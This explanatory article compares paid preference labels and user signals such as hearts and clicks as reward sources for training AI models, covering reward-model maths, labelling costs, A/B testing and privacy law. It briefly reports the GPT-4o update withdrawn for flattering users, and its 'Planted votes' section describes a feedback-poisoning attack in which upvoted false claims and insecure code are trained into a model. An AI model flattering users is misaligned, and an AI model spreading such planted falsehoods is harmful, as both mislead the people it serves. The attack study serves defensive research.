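# Human Preference Labels and Business Signals as Sources of Reward for AI Models

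## Two sources of reward

A language model that has only learned to predict text from the internet makes a poor assistant. Developers improve it partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, each response receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Software can often check a sum or a computer program and supply the reward. But nobody can write down a rule that separates good advice, summaries or conversations from poor ones, so developers have to learn the reward from people.

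The reward for an AI model can come from two kinds of record. A preference label is a judgement by a paid annotator of which of two responses is better. A business signal is a record of user behaviour that a product collects anyway, such as a click, a thumbs-up, a purchase or a return visit. Developers can use either kind to train a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a number, which serves as the reward. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, some teams also have an AI model do part of the judging, though outsiders do not know what proportion it does for the latest models.

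### Training on comparisons

OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), is a good example of the procedure with paid labels. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers on which it fine-tuned GPT-3 directly. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, which gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons per ranking. A reward model learned to predict which response in each pair the contractors had ranked higher. In the last stage, OpenAI trained the language model on about 31,000 prompts, with the reward model's scores as the only measure of quality. Annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

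Training uses a reward model because human labels are scarce and training needs many scores. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) taught a model to continue stories in a cheerful style. A reward model trained on 5,000 human choices scored the two million training episodes. They asked people to choose among continuations because people had trouble rating consistently on an absolute scale.

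Turning choices into scores takes a formula. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is a close relative of the Elo ratings in chess. Each response has a score r, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. When the scores are equal, the probability is 50%.

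Suppose that annotators compare A with B 100 times and choose A 75 times. The odds are 3 to 1, which corresponds to a score gap of the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. Suppose they also prefer B to a third response, C, 75 times in 100. Then A scores 2.20 higher than C, and the formula gives a 90% chance, or odds of 9 to 1, that A would beat C, although nobody has compared the two. Scores of 2.2, 1.1 and 0 fit these choices, and so do 102.2, 101.1 and 100, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. A high score therefore does not mean that a response is correct. As Lambert stresses, the chosen response is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of the responses may be wrong.

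In practice hardly any pair gets a hundred votes, so the reward model has to apply what it learns from one pair to others. It is a language model with an output layer that produces one number. Training adjusts it to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible, by reducing a loss that for each pair is −ln P(chosen beats rejected). At a gap of 1.10, the loss is 0.29 for a vote for A and 1.39 for a vote for B. A vote for B also changes the gap three times as much as a vote for A, in the opposite direction, so 25 votes for B balance 75 votes for A and the gap stays where it is. A mistaken vote against a clear favourite therefore changes the gap more than a correct vote does.

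The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues tested predicted annotators' choices about as often as two annotators agreed with each other. The models were right 72.4% of the time for annotators whose labels they had trained on and 69.6% of the time for other annotators.

### The penalty for drifting

A reward model knows only the sort of response that people have judged. As training pushes the language model towards new kinds of text, the scores turn into guesses, and a response can earn a high score because the guess is wrong. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

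R = r − β · ln(p / p₀)

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, p₀ is the probability that the starting model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, so practitioners call this a KL penalty. For example, if a response scores 2, β is 0.1, and the model has become 20 times as likely as its starting version to write that response, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3, and the reward falls to about 1.7.

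The ideal solution under this reward has a simple form: multiply each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Apply that to A and B, with their gap of 1.10. At β = 1 the odds of A against B triple. At β = 0.1 they grow by a factor of 3 to the tenth power, about 59,000. Real training stops well short of the ideal, but the direction is clear. A weak penalty turns a mild preference into near certainty, and it does the same to a mild error in the scores. (In their summarisation runs Ziegler and colleagues set β at 0.1 and 0.03.)

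The penalty limits the damage from a bad reward but does not improve the reward. To improve it, developers collect new judgements of the updated model's outputs and retrain the reward model on them.

### What a product records

The same procedure can use business signals in its first step. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with the heart that users of its chatbot can attach to a message. The reward model learns from whether each message got a heart, rather than from comparisons between two responses, and estimates the probability that a message will get one. The later steps, including the penalty for drift, are much the same.

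A heart, like a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or any other emoji, is a deliberate reaction that usually shows whether the user is pleased. But only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart, so Meta had to raise the share of hearted messages in its training data to 10%.

Users' ordinary behaviour is far more plentiful than preference labels. Users copy an answer, ask for a new one, rephrase the question, carry on or leave, all without thinking about rating the product. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its Composer model on behaviour like this. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report on whether an edit stays in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Such feedback comes within an hour of a suggested edit, and the company can ship a retrained model as often as every five hours. They describe the objective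 as noisy and say it needs large batches of data. Someone also has to interpret the behaviour, because a user who reads a useful answer and closes the window leaves the same trace as one who gave up.

Another kind of signal is an outcome, such as a purchase, a support ticket that stays closed, or a customer who is still active after two weeks. Han and colleagues counted users as retained if they were active between 8 and 14 days after their first active day. Outcomes are the closest signal to what a business wants, and they are often closer than a thumbs-up to what the user wants. But they come late, and a single outcome has to serve as the reward for dozens of responses, any of which may have helped or done harm. Han and colleagues warn that such distant signals can be much harder to model than hearts. The boundaries between these kinds of signal are loose, since an edit that stays in the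 code for an hour is passing behaviour but is closer to an outcome if it stays for a year.

### Three ways a record can mislead

Some errors are random, meaning that they have nothing to do with the content of the response. An annotator may click on the wrong answer, or a user may hit the thumbs-down by accident. These errors average out over many records. It is hard to tell how common they are, because people disagree partly out of carelessness and partly because their tastes differ. The annotators who supplied InstructGPT's training labels agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues agreed about 60% of the time when choosing the best of four texts by criteria they had set themselves, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

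Bias is error in a consistent direction that collecting more data does not remove. Annotators tend to favour the longer of two answers, for example, and adding a thousand more annotators with the same habit only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. Business signals such as copying can also be biased. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) points out that people copy a satisfactory factual answer but rarely copy a reply in open conversation, even one they liked a lot. A reward model trained to treat every uncopied reply as bad will therefore undervalue conversation. This is selection bias, which occurs when some users or responses are more likely than others to produce a record.

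A record can also be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. An annotator with no medical training may reliably judge which of two answers about a drug reads better without knowing which one gives the right dose. Ziegler and colleagues found a milder case in 2019, when their annotators preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles, even though the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the source. The annotators had apparently rewarded copying instead of good summarising, because copied sentences are usually true and copying is quick to check.

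Hearts have the same weakness. In Meta's data, users often gave them to messages that closed a conversation warmly, and Han and colleagues found that the reward model trained on hearts was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones. The model had learned to predict which responses people would heart, which is different from predicting which ones helped them.

Bias is not always easy to distinguish from measuring the wrong thing. If raters prefer long answers, their labels can be seen as a biased measure of quality or as an exact measure of something else. In practice, the important question is whether anyone can estimate the error and subtract it. If nobody can, the remedy is to collect a different kind of data, and more of the same kind will not help.

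### A/B tests

Companies usually judge a newly trained model by an A/B test, which assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares their behaviour. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike in traits such as age and mood, apart from chance differences. A difference in behaviour too large to be due to chance must therefore come from the product.

Han and colleagues tested three versions of the model at once, with at least a million prompts for each. The ordinary model received about 1,000 hearts per million prompts, and a version lightly trained on hearts received about 1,097. They calculated a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 187 for the difference of 97, so the gain is probably real but its size is very uncertain. The interval may also be too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent. The test assigned users rather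 than prompts to each version, so a user who puts hearts on everything is counted many times.

Random assignment also doesn't ensure that a test measures the right behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's small tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. These seemed favourable for the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because the model flattered its users.

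### Which source, or what mixture

Each source is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what serves users, which cannot be measured directly. Paid annotators can read carefully, follow written instructions and compare two responses side by side, but they did not write the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their annotators had to guess what the user intended, and that the result reflected the preferences of a specific group of people, mostly those annotators and the researchers. Users know what they wanted but seldom say so, and their behavior has many causes besides the quality of the response.

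Companies already combine the two sources, in different proportions. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat system whose reward comes mainly from a model trained on preference data, with models of user behaviour in an auxiliary role. The paper's reason is that behavioural signals stay noisy even after heavy filtering, while developers can control the quality of preference data. Meta's experiment gave a weight of 0.7 to helpfulness, based on annotators' judgments, and 0.3 to safety, then added hearts from users at 0.1 or 0.3. Cursor relies on user behaviour for its frequent updates.

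These choices also depend on money. Every label adds to the cost, and Lambert gives about $500,000 as an example of a smaller contract, whereas a product with millions of users produces signals whether or not anyone trains on them. The question is which source, or which mixture of the two, gives the reward that serves users best for a given budget.

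## What a human preference label costs

Hardly anyone publishes the price of a single preference label. Lambert calls collecting this data one of the most opaque parts of the whole procedure. *RLAIF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2023) gives one of the few public figures. It estimates that paying a person to compare two summaries of a Reddit post would cost about 67 cents. The estimate is based on the price of Google Cloud's annotation service at the time, about 11 cents per 50 words, and an average of 304 words for the post and both summaries combined.

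That price applies to short texts that any fluent reader can judge. Comparing two diagnoses or two computer programs costs far more.

### From an hour's pay to a usable label

The price of one usable label is roughly

c = (w · t) / (s · a) + F / N

Here w is the annotator's hourly pay, t is the time in hours that one comparison takes, s is the fraction of the buyer's money that reaches the annotator, and a is the fraction of labels that pass quality checks. F is the total fixed cost, such as writing guidelines and training annotators, and N is the number of usable labels over which that cost is spread.

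Labellers' pay varies widely. Critics faulted OpenAI for outsourcing labelling work, which helped make ChatGPT less toxic, to Kenyans who earned less than $2 an hour (Fortune, 2024). The American company Mercor recruits better-paid labellers, including doctors, lawyers and researchers with doctorates, to judge models' answers. Mercor pays these contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, according to a report by The Information that 茄子 (2026) summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*. A buyer therefore spends about $1.50 for every dollar a specialist receives.

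The time a label takes depends on how much the annotator has to read and what else the buyer asks for. Meta's annotators for *CharacterFlywheel* read a description of the chat character and the conversation so far before comparing two replies. They also answered questions about the replies, such as whether one was a needless refusal, and sometimes rewrote poor ones. Some judged only the last reply in an existing conversation, while others held the conversation themselves and judged the replies at every turn.

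Ranking several responses at once reduces how much annotators have to read. InstructGPT's annotators ranked up to nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons, which would require reading 72 responses if each pair were judged separately. But the comparisons are not independent, so one mistake, such as ranking the best of nine responses last, makes eight of them wrong. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model overfitted when they shuffled comparisons from different rankings together, so they kept the comparisons from each ranking together during training.

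The table below applies the formula to three kinds of annotator, leaving out fixed costs. The vendor's one-third share is Mercor's figure. The pay, the times and the 20% of labels that the buyer discards are assumptions, chosen to show how the parts multiply.

| | Crowd worker | Trained annotator | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour | $10 | $25 | $120 |
| Minutes per comparison | 2 | 6 | 20 |
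| Pay per comparison | $0.33 | $2.50 | $40 |
| With the vendor's share | $0.50 | $3.75 | $60 |
| Per usable label | $0.63 | $4.69 | $75 |
| With three annotators per pair | $1.88 | $14.06 | $225 |

A label from the specialist costs 120 times as much as one from the crowd worker, because the specialist's time costs 12 times as much per hour and each label takes ten times as long.

At these prices, the $500,000 contract in Lambert's example buys about 107,000 usable labels from trained annotators or 6,700 from specialists. If the buyer's own staff spend another $50,000 on guidelines and supervision, that adds 47 cents to the cost of each trained-annotator label and $7.50 to the cost of each specialist label.

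In such a contract, as Lambert describes it, the buyer and vendor first agree on instructions, long documents that set priorities and cover awkward cases. The labels then arrive in weekly batches, typically over six weeks. The first weeks are mainly for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard more of those batches than of later ones. Discarding one of six equal batches raises the effective price of each remaining label by 20%, and discarding two raises it by 50%. The buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week, but a first-time team may see no improvement and still have to accept the remaining batches. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data is probably never used in a final model.

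*AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 硅星人, reports that model developers now calculate the return on the data they buy, train with and without a purchased batch to see whether it helps, and blacklist suppliers whose data are very poor. Expensive work also needs checking. According to the article, OpenAI stopped using the programming test SWE-bench Verified after it examined 138 of the problems and found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

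### What the industry spends

Estimates of total spending cover much more than preference labels. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue puts spending on outside data vendors at about $7 billion a year, excluding laboratories' in-house work, and expects it to grow more than tenfold by 2030. 茄子 reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models. By July, Mercor said it had reached $2 billion in annual recurring revenue, as Lazarus (2026) reports in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*. The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes figure cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

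PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* reports that OpenAI expected to pay $500 million for training data of all kinds in one year and less in later years.

None of these figures shows how much of the spending goes on comparisons between two responses. That share may well be falling, since 硅星人 reports that demand has moved from labelling towards complete tasks, simulated environments where models can practise them, and software that checks the results.

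*Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, by Zhu and Kang, bases its claim on a comparison between the estimated 2024 revenue of labelling companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor and the computing cost of six leading models released that year, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The labelling total was about 3.1 times as high. But the revenue came from all of the companies' customers and projects, successful or not, while the computing cost covers only each model's final training run. It excludes earlier experiments, which can use a great deal of computing power, and the construction of data centres.

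A broader measure of computing gives the opposite result. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That exceeds willdepue's estimate of what the whole industry pays data vendors in a year, although Anthropic's figure presumably also includes the cost of running its models for customers.

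Zhu and Kang also compare costs for individual models. Reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about $500,000 of computing and some 140,000 training problems. At $100 a problem, human labelling would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much. The $100 is their assumption, and a plausible price for a specialist's work. They point out that even at a tenth of that price, the data would cost about three times as much as the computing. At the 67 cents of the Reddit comparison, though, 140,000 items would cost about $94,000, less than a fifth of the computing bill. Whether human data costs more than computing therefore depends mostly on who does the judging.

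### One judge or three

The usual way to buy more reliable labels is to have several people judge the same pair. They often disagree, and a simple model shows what the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's annotators implies. Suppose that each pair has a true preference and that each annotator independently records the opposite with probability ε, the flip rate. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

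P(agree) = (1 − ε)² + ε²

If all disagreement between labelers came from random error, 72.6% agreement would mean that each labeler picks the wrong response about 16% of the time. Even a perfect reward model would then match only about 84% of individual labels. In practice, some of the disagreement is a matter of taste.

Keeping only unanimous labels is expensive. When three people choose between two responses, they either all agree or split two to one, and in a split only one of the three possible pairs of annotators agrees. If q is the average agreement between two annotators, the share of unanimous votes is therefore (3q − 1)/2. At 72.6% agreement, 59% of votes are unanimous, so a buyer who keeps only those comparisons pays for about five labels for each one kept.

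In *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta tested whether the extra labels are worth buying. Three annotators independently judged which of two chat replies was more engaging, in pairs sampled from real users' conversations. Meta then trained reward models on three versions of the data: only the unanimous pairs, all the labels including contradictory ones, and one randomly chosen label per pair. It tested each model on single random labels and on unanimous ones. The "pointwise" models scored each reply separately, while the "pairwise" models took both replies together and picked one. The table gives the percentage of test labels each model predicted correctly.

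| Training data | Pointwise, single labels | Pointwise, unanimous labels | Pairwise, single labels | Pairwise, unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 59.01 | 66.84 | 59.10 | 67.08 |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.02 | 70.86 | 60.60 | 72.87 |
| All labels | 58.94 | 70.59 | 61.50 | 72.08 |
| One random label per pair | 60.18 | 70.96 | 60.70 | 72.50 |

One label per pair was enough for training. Models trained on one randomly chosen label per pair did about as well on the unanimous test set as models trained on unanimous pairs, with a third of the labels. A reward model learns from many pairs, so errors in the training labels partly cancel out. The experiment may understate the case for single labels, because Meta kept the set of pairs fixed. A buyer could spend the two-thirds of the money saved on new pairs, which cover more kinds of conversation.

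In testing, however, wrong labels pull every model's score towards 50% and so shrink the gap between a good model and a better one. If 30% of the test labels are wrong, a model that is right 70% of the time scores 58%, and one that is right 75% of the time scores 60%. The pointwise models improved on the baseline by about four percentage points on unanimous labels, but by 0 to 1.2 points on single labels.

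A large enough set of single labels would reliably show a small improvement, so Meta's conclusion that measuring improvement requires several judgements per pair is a little too strong. The pairwise models also gained 1.5 to 2.4 points on the single labels. Unanimous pairs also tend to be easier. A model that predicts 71% of them correctly would probably do worse on pairs people disagree about, and a company can't measure that if it tests only on unanimous pairs.

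The practical lesson is to collect one label per training pair and keep repeated labels for a smaller test set. With 50,000 training pairs labeled once and 2,000 test pairs labeled three times, that takes 56,000 labels, or about $263,000 at the trained annotator's price of $4.69 per label. Labeling every pair three times would cost about $732,000. Meta limits the finding to engagement, which is a matter of taste, and warns that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement.

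### Labels that go stale

A label also loses value as the model changes. Lambert advises buyers to collect preferences on outputs from the current family of models, because different models write in different ways. Labels that a team cannot use promptly in training often go to waste.

*CharacterFlywheel* gives figures for this loss. Meta collected four batches of labels between September and December 2024 and retrained its reward model after each one. The next table shows how often the pointwise model predicted the labels in a new batch, before and after training on that batch.

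| New batch | Existing conversations, before | After | Live conversations, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| November | 55.7% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| December | 61.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% | 66.9% |

On live conversations, the existing reward model's accuracy for the October and November batches was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Retraining raised it by 12 to 17 percentage points. Live labels take more of an annotator's time and were also harder to predict, even after retraining. Meta attributes the difficulty to the changing nature of a real conversation.

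Nearly all of the September reward model's loss of accuracy came with the first new batch, rather than building steadily as the labels aged. It predicted 57.2% of October's labels on existing conversations, 55.8% of November's and 57.5% of December's. The December model predicted September's labels slightly better than the September model had, so the old labels had not become wrong. New instructions are unlikely to be the main cause, because Meta kept its guidelines largely unchanged. More probably, each batch reflected its own mixture of prompts, replies and annotators, and the reward model learned preferences that held for that mixture. Some of the improvement after retraining may also come from learning a batch's peculiarities.

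A developer that keeps updating its model has to buy new labels with every round, so the price of one label understates the cost of keeping the reward accurate.

### Labels written by a model

Developers can label some preference pairs without a judge. Lambert gives the example of a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A developer can ask a model for the poem with and without that condition, then record the poem written with it as the better answer to the full request. The pair costs only the computing needed to write two poems. The method works only where a rule determines which response is better.

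A developer can instead ask an AI model to choose between responses. Lee, Phatale and colleagues estimated the cost in 2023 from OpenAI's prices for GPT-4. They ran each comparison twice, reversing the order of the responses the second time, because models tend to favour a response for its position. Each run took 830 tokens (words or pieces of words) of instructions and text, plus 61 tokens in which the model wrote out its reasoning. The two runs together cost about 6 cents, less than a tenth of the 67 cents for a person.

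The price has since fallen much further. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million tokens written when it came out in October 2025. At those rates, the same pair of readings costs about a fifth of a cent. If the model reasons for 2,000 tokens for each reading, the label costs about 2 cents, which is less than half a percent of the $4.69 for a trained annotator.

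AI-written labels were already of respectable quality in 2023. In the Google experiments, a version of the PaLM 2 model agreed with human preferences between summaries 78% of the time, about as often as people agree with one another on such tasks. Lee, Phatale and colleagues then trained one summariser on AI-written labels and another on human ones. People preferred the summariser trained on AI labels to an ordinary fine-tuned model in 71% of comparisons, and the one trained on human labels in 73%, a difference too small to show that either method was better.

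Cheap AI labels still need to be checked against more expensive human labels. Measuring an AI judge's agreement with people to within three percentage points takes about 730 human labels when agreement is around 78%. Those labels cost roughly $3,400 from trained annotators and $55,000 from specialists. The check also needs repeating when the product changes. An AI judge can label a new batch of conversations overnight, but it can't detect that users' tastes have shifted unless someone supplies evidence from people.

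Running an AI judge again helps less than asking another person, because the model is likely to repeat its mistakes, while different annotators may be careless about different pairs. High agreement between the AI judge and annotators does not rule out consistent mistakes by the judge either. If both favour long answers, they will agree often, and the agreement rate will be highest where both make the same mistake.

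## What a business signal costs

Once a product is running, recording one more click or heart costs almost nothing, but learning something from those records costs money. It can take millions of conversations, weeks of waiting, legal work and protection against abuse. Some users also get worse answers while the company learns.

### Rare reactions

Users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about one message in a thousand, so Meta needs a lot of traffic to tell whether a new model earns more of them. In an A/B test, each version of the product needs roughly this many prompts:

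n ≈ 16 · p(1 − p) / Δ²

Here p is the share of messages that normally get a reaction, and Δ is the smallest change in that share that the test should detect. The 16 comes from two conventions. Testers usually accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and they want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the test's power). To meet both, the true difference must be 2.8 times its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in measuring it. The square of that standard error is 2p(1 − p)/n, and 2 × 2.8² is about 16.

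Suppose hearts rise by 10%, from 1,000 per million messages to 1,100. Then p is 0.001, Δ is 0.0001, and each version needs about 1.6 million prompts. The table gives the number of prompts for other rates and relative changes.

| Messages with a reaction | 10% change | 5% change | 1% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6 million | 6.4 million | 160 million |
| 1% | 158,000 | 634,000 | 15.8 million |
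| 10% | 14,400 | 57,600 | 1.4 million |
| 50% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 160,000 |

As long as reactions are rare, a 10% change takes about 1,600 of them per version, however many messages it takes to collect them.

Meta's own test was fairly small. With a million prompts per version, it had only about a 60% chance of detecting a true gain of 10%. A measured gain had to reach almost 9% to be statistically significant, and the lightly trained version's gain of 9.7% was only slightly above that threshold. If its true gain was 5%, four out of five such tests would have found no significant gain, and the rest would have measured a gain of almost 9% or more.

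The test needs more prompts than this because reactions from the same user are correlated. If each user sends m prompts and the correlation between one user's reactions is ρ, the test needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many prompts. If we assume ten prompts per user and a correlation of 0.1, the number rises from 1.6 million to about 3 million.

An experiment with paid labels is far smaller. If annotators prefer the new model's answers in 55% of comparisons, about 780 comparisons give an 80% chance of distinguishing that from an even split. At the trained annotator's price of $4.69 per comparison, they cost about $3,700. But the annotators' preference is a different quantity from the rate of hearts, so a company that wants to know how its own users react still has to run the larger test.

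Training a reward model takes even more traffic. Han and colleagues used a million examples, 100,000 of which had hearts. At one heart per thousand messages, those hearts came from about 100 million messages.

### Late outcomes

Waiting for outcomes such as purchases and return visits is itself a drawback. Under Meta's definition of retention, a company must wait two weeks after a user's first active day to know whether that user stayed. A test that enrols new users for a week therefore takes three weeks. Cursor could ship 100 versions of its model in that time at its fastest pace of one retrained model every five hours. The result would then apply to a model that the company had long since replaced, and many users would have tried several versions before deciding whether to stay.

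The company also has to work out which responses brought the user back, a problem researchers call credit assignment. Suppose that half of new users normally return and a better model raises this to 52%. By the formula, detecting that gain takes 10,000 users per version, which many products have. Now suppose that each user received 40 responses, all of which contributed equally to the gain. The effect of a single response is then 40 times smaller, and measuring it takes 1,600 times as many users, or 16 million per version. Training a reward model takes fewer because it can pool similar responses from many conversations. Even so, retention is much better suited to judging a whole model than to scoring one answer.

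In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) met the same problem when they trained a model to write social media posts, using likes, replies and reposts on Bluesky as the signal. Each post produces only one outcome, and a poor result may reflect bad writing, bad timing, a small audience or the platform's algorithm. They collected different people's posts about the same article, then adjusted each post's score by subtracting the average score of its author's recent posts with links, usually the last five.

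Subtracting an author's average score from a new post's score makes sense because ten likes mean more for an unknown writer than for a famous one. But an average of only five posts is unreliable. If four of them got 5 likes and one got 500, the average is 104, and a good new post with 20 likes scores −84.

### Learning at users' expense

A paid annotator can reject a bad answer before any customer sees it, but a company that relies on business signals learns that users dislike an answer only after showing it to them. If a new model answers one more prompt in every 100 badly than the old model does, a test with 1.6 million prompts per version produces 16,000 extra bad answers.

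Showing the new model to only 5% of users and comparing them with the other 95% roughly halves the damage. The new model then needs about 840,000 prompts, because the much larger comparison group adds little chance error. But the whole test needs 17 million prompts instead of 3.2 million, so it takes longer.

Measuring a business signal can mean deliberately giving users a less helpful model. The version that Meta trained most heavily on hearts scored 16% lower for helpfulness than the ordinary model, and Meta still gave it at least a million real prompts to see how users would react. A reward model can reduce the need for such tests by screening candidates first. For ten earlier models, the reward model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts once users had the model. This screening protects users only from models that would earn fewer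 hearts, and the version trained most heavily on hearts did not earn fewer.

Serious failures are the worst case, because they are rare and few users report them. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 prompts and one in 100 affected users reports it, about 300 people have to experience it, in about 30 million prompts, before there is a 95% chance of receiving at least one report. Paid testers can write risky prompts and find such a failure sooner, if they think to test for it.

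### Consent and privacy

A reaction is of little use for training without the conversation around it, which may contain medical details, a client's documents or a child's questions. For *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. Anthropic had asked users to opt in until it changed its policy in the autumn of 2025.

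Most of these companies now offer a setting that stops training on ordinary chats, but rating a response with a thumbs up or down can override it. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company may train on the entire conversation a user rates, even if that user has opted out. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, feedback from a user who has switched off the relevant setting includes the last 24 hours of chats, along with any uploaded files. Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years. According to *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic removes the link to the user's identity, then stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it.

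*Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) criticises this arrangement as automatic consent. The arrangement also distorts the data, since users who opt out disappear from the ordinary conversations but not from the rated ones. It still has labour costs, too. Google's reviewers read a sample of chats and suggest better responses, and OpenAI reportedly pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*).

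OpenAI does not train on data from its business products or API unless the customer opts in, and King and colleagues found that such exclusions were typical. A developer's models may therefore do a great deal of professional work that the developer cannot train on.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data. Google mostly relies on another basis, "legitimate interests", under which a company must weigh its interests against those of the people whose data it uses. Google asks for consent only for certain data, such as voice recordings. Whether legitimate interests can justify AI training has been disputed. On October 21, 2026, the member states agreed on a text that would write this basis into the GDPR for AI, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus*. Companies would not need consent, but people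 could still object, and companies would have to delete any sensitive data they found in their training sets, or at least keep it out of the model's outputs. The text is not law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027.

Cornelißen reads the text as keeping the duty to weigh interests, but the campaign group noyb argues in *EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" for AI companies* (2026) that the text would simply presume that the company's interest prevails. Meanwhile, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which leads EU supervision of several global technology companies, announced on December 4 that it had been in contact with them about AI agents and related training (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, 2026).

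The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. California gives residents the right to see and delete their data and to limit the use of sensitive information, but does not forbid companies to collect it. A few of the state chatbot bills in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) would restrict training on minors' data. Still, King and colleagues point to three cases in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies delete both the personal data they had trained on and the resulting algorithms, though none involved a large language model developer.

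### Planted votes

Anyone with an account can vote on responses, including people who want to change the model. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what an attacker could achieve using only prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes produces a false statement, then upvotes the statement whenever it appears. When the developer trains on the votes, the model becomes more likely to repeat the statement to other people.

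In one experiment, 200 of 2,000 training examples promoted an invented animal. A small open model chose the false claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions before the attack and in up to 65% afterwards. For fake financial news, about 100 planted votes were enough for a statistically significant effect. Even when they were mixed with 10,000 ordinary votes, the model picked the false answer 73% of the time, compared with 34% without the planted votes. Hillel and colleagues suggest that planted votes all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary votes are about other subjects and do little to offset them.

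The attack was much weaker in open conversation. At first the model went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the fake news, and when half of 10,000 votes were planted, false claims appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to induce. After 200 planted votes, the model wrote a particular security flaw into 60% of its solutions, probably because it could already write such code and needed little extra training to do so. A different training method also reduced the effect on multiple-choice questions to about 11%.

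These were simulations that trained models with 7 billion parameters directly on the votes, whereas commercial systems may filter out suspicious feedback. But one person could cast 100 votes in an afternoon, so a company would be unwise to assume that honest users will outweigh an attacker. The company can cap the votes it counts from each account, though this loses some honest feedback. Paid annotators can cheat as well, but the buyer knows who they are and can check their work.

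### Who has the traffic

A start-up whose product answers 10,000 messages a day would need 27 years to collect Meta's 100,000 hearts. Testing for a 10% change in hearts would take most of a year. With a more common signal, such as one that produces a usable record for one message in ten, the same test would take three days.

Firms without a product have to get their reward signal from other sources, such as public data or purchased labels. Krishnan and Evans used public posts because they had no traffic of their own. They couldn't publish thousands of variants, so they scored the model's new posts by how closely they resembled successful old ones. Noyb fears that the proposed European rule would widen the gap between most European companies and the American giants, which hold much more data.

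Size also determines the price of each signal, because almost all of that price is the fixed part, F/N, of the earlier formula for the price of a label. If engineers, lawyers and protection against abuse cost $600,000 a year, 100,000 hearts cost $6 each, which is more than a trained annotator's label, while 10 million signals cost 6 cents each.

Both sources also require a training run for each version tested. Han and colleagues used 256 of Nvidia's H100 chips for one to two days, which would cost between $15,000 and $31,000 at an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour. The table compares the other costs, using the examples above. Mistakes in labels can reach users too if nobody catches them before release.

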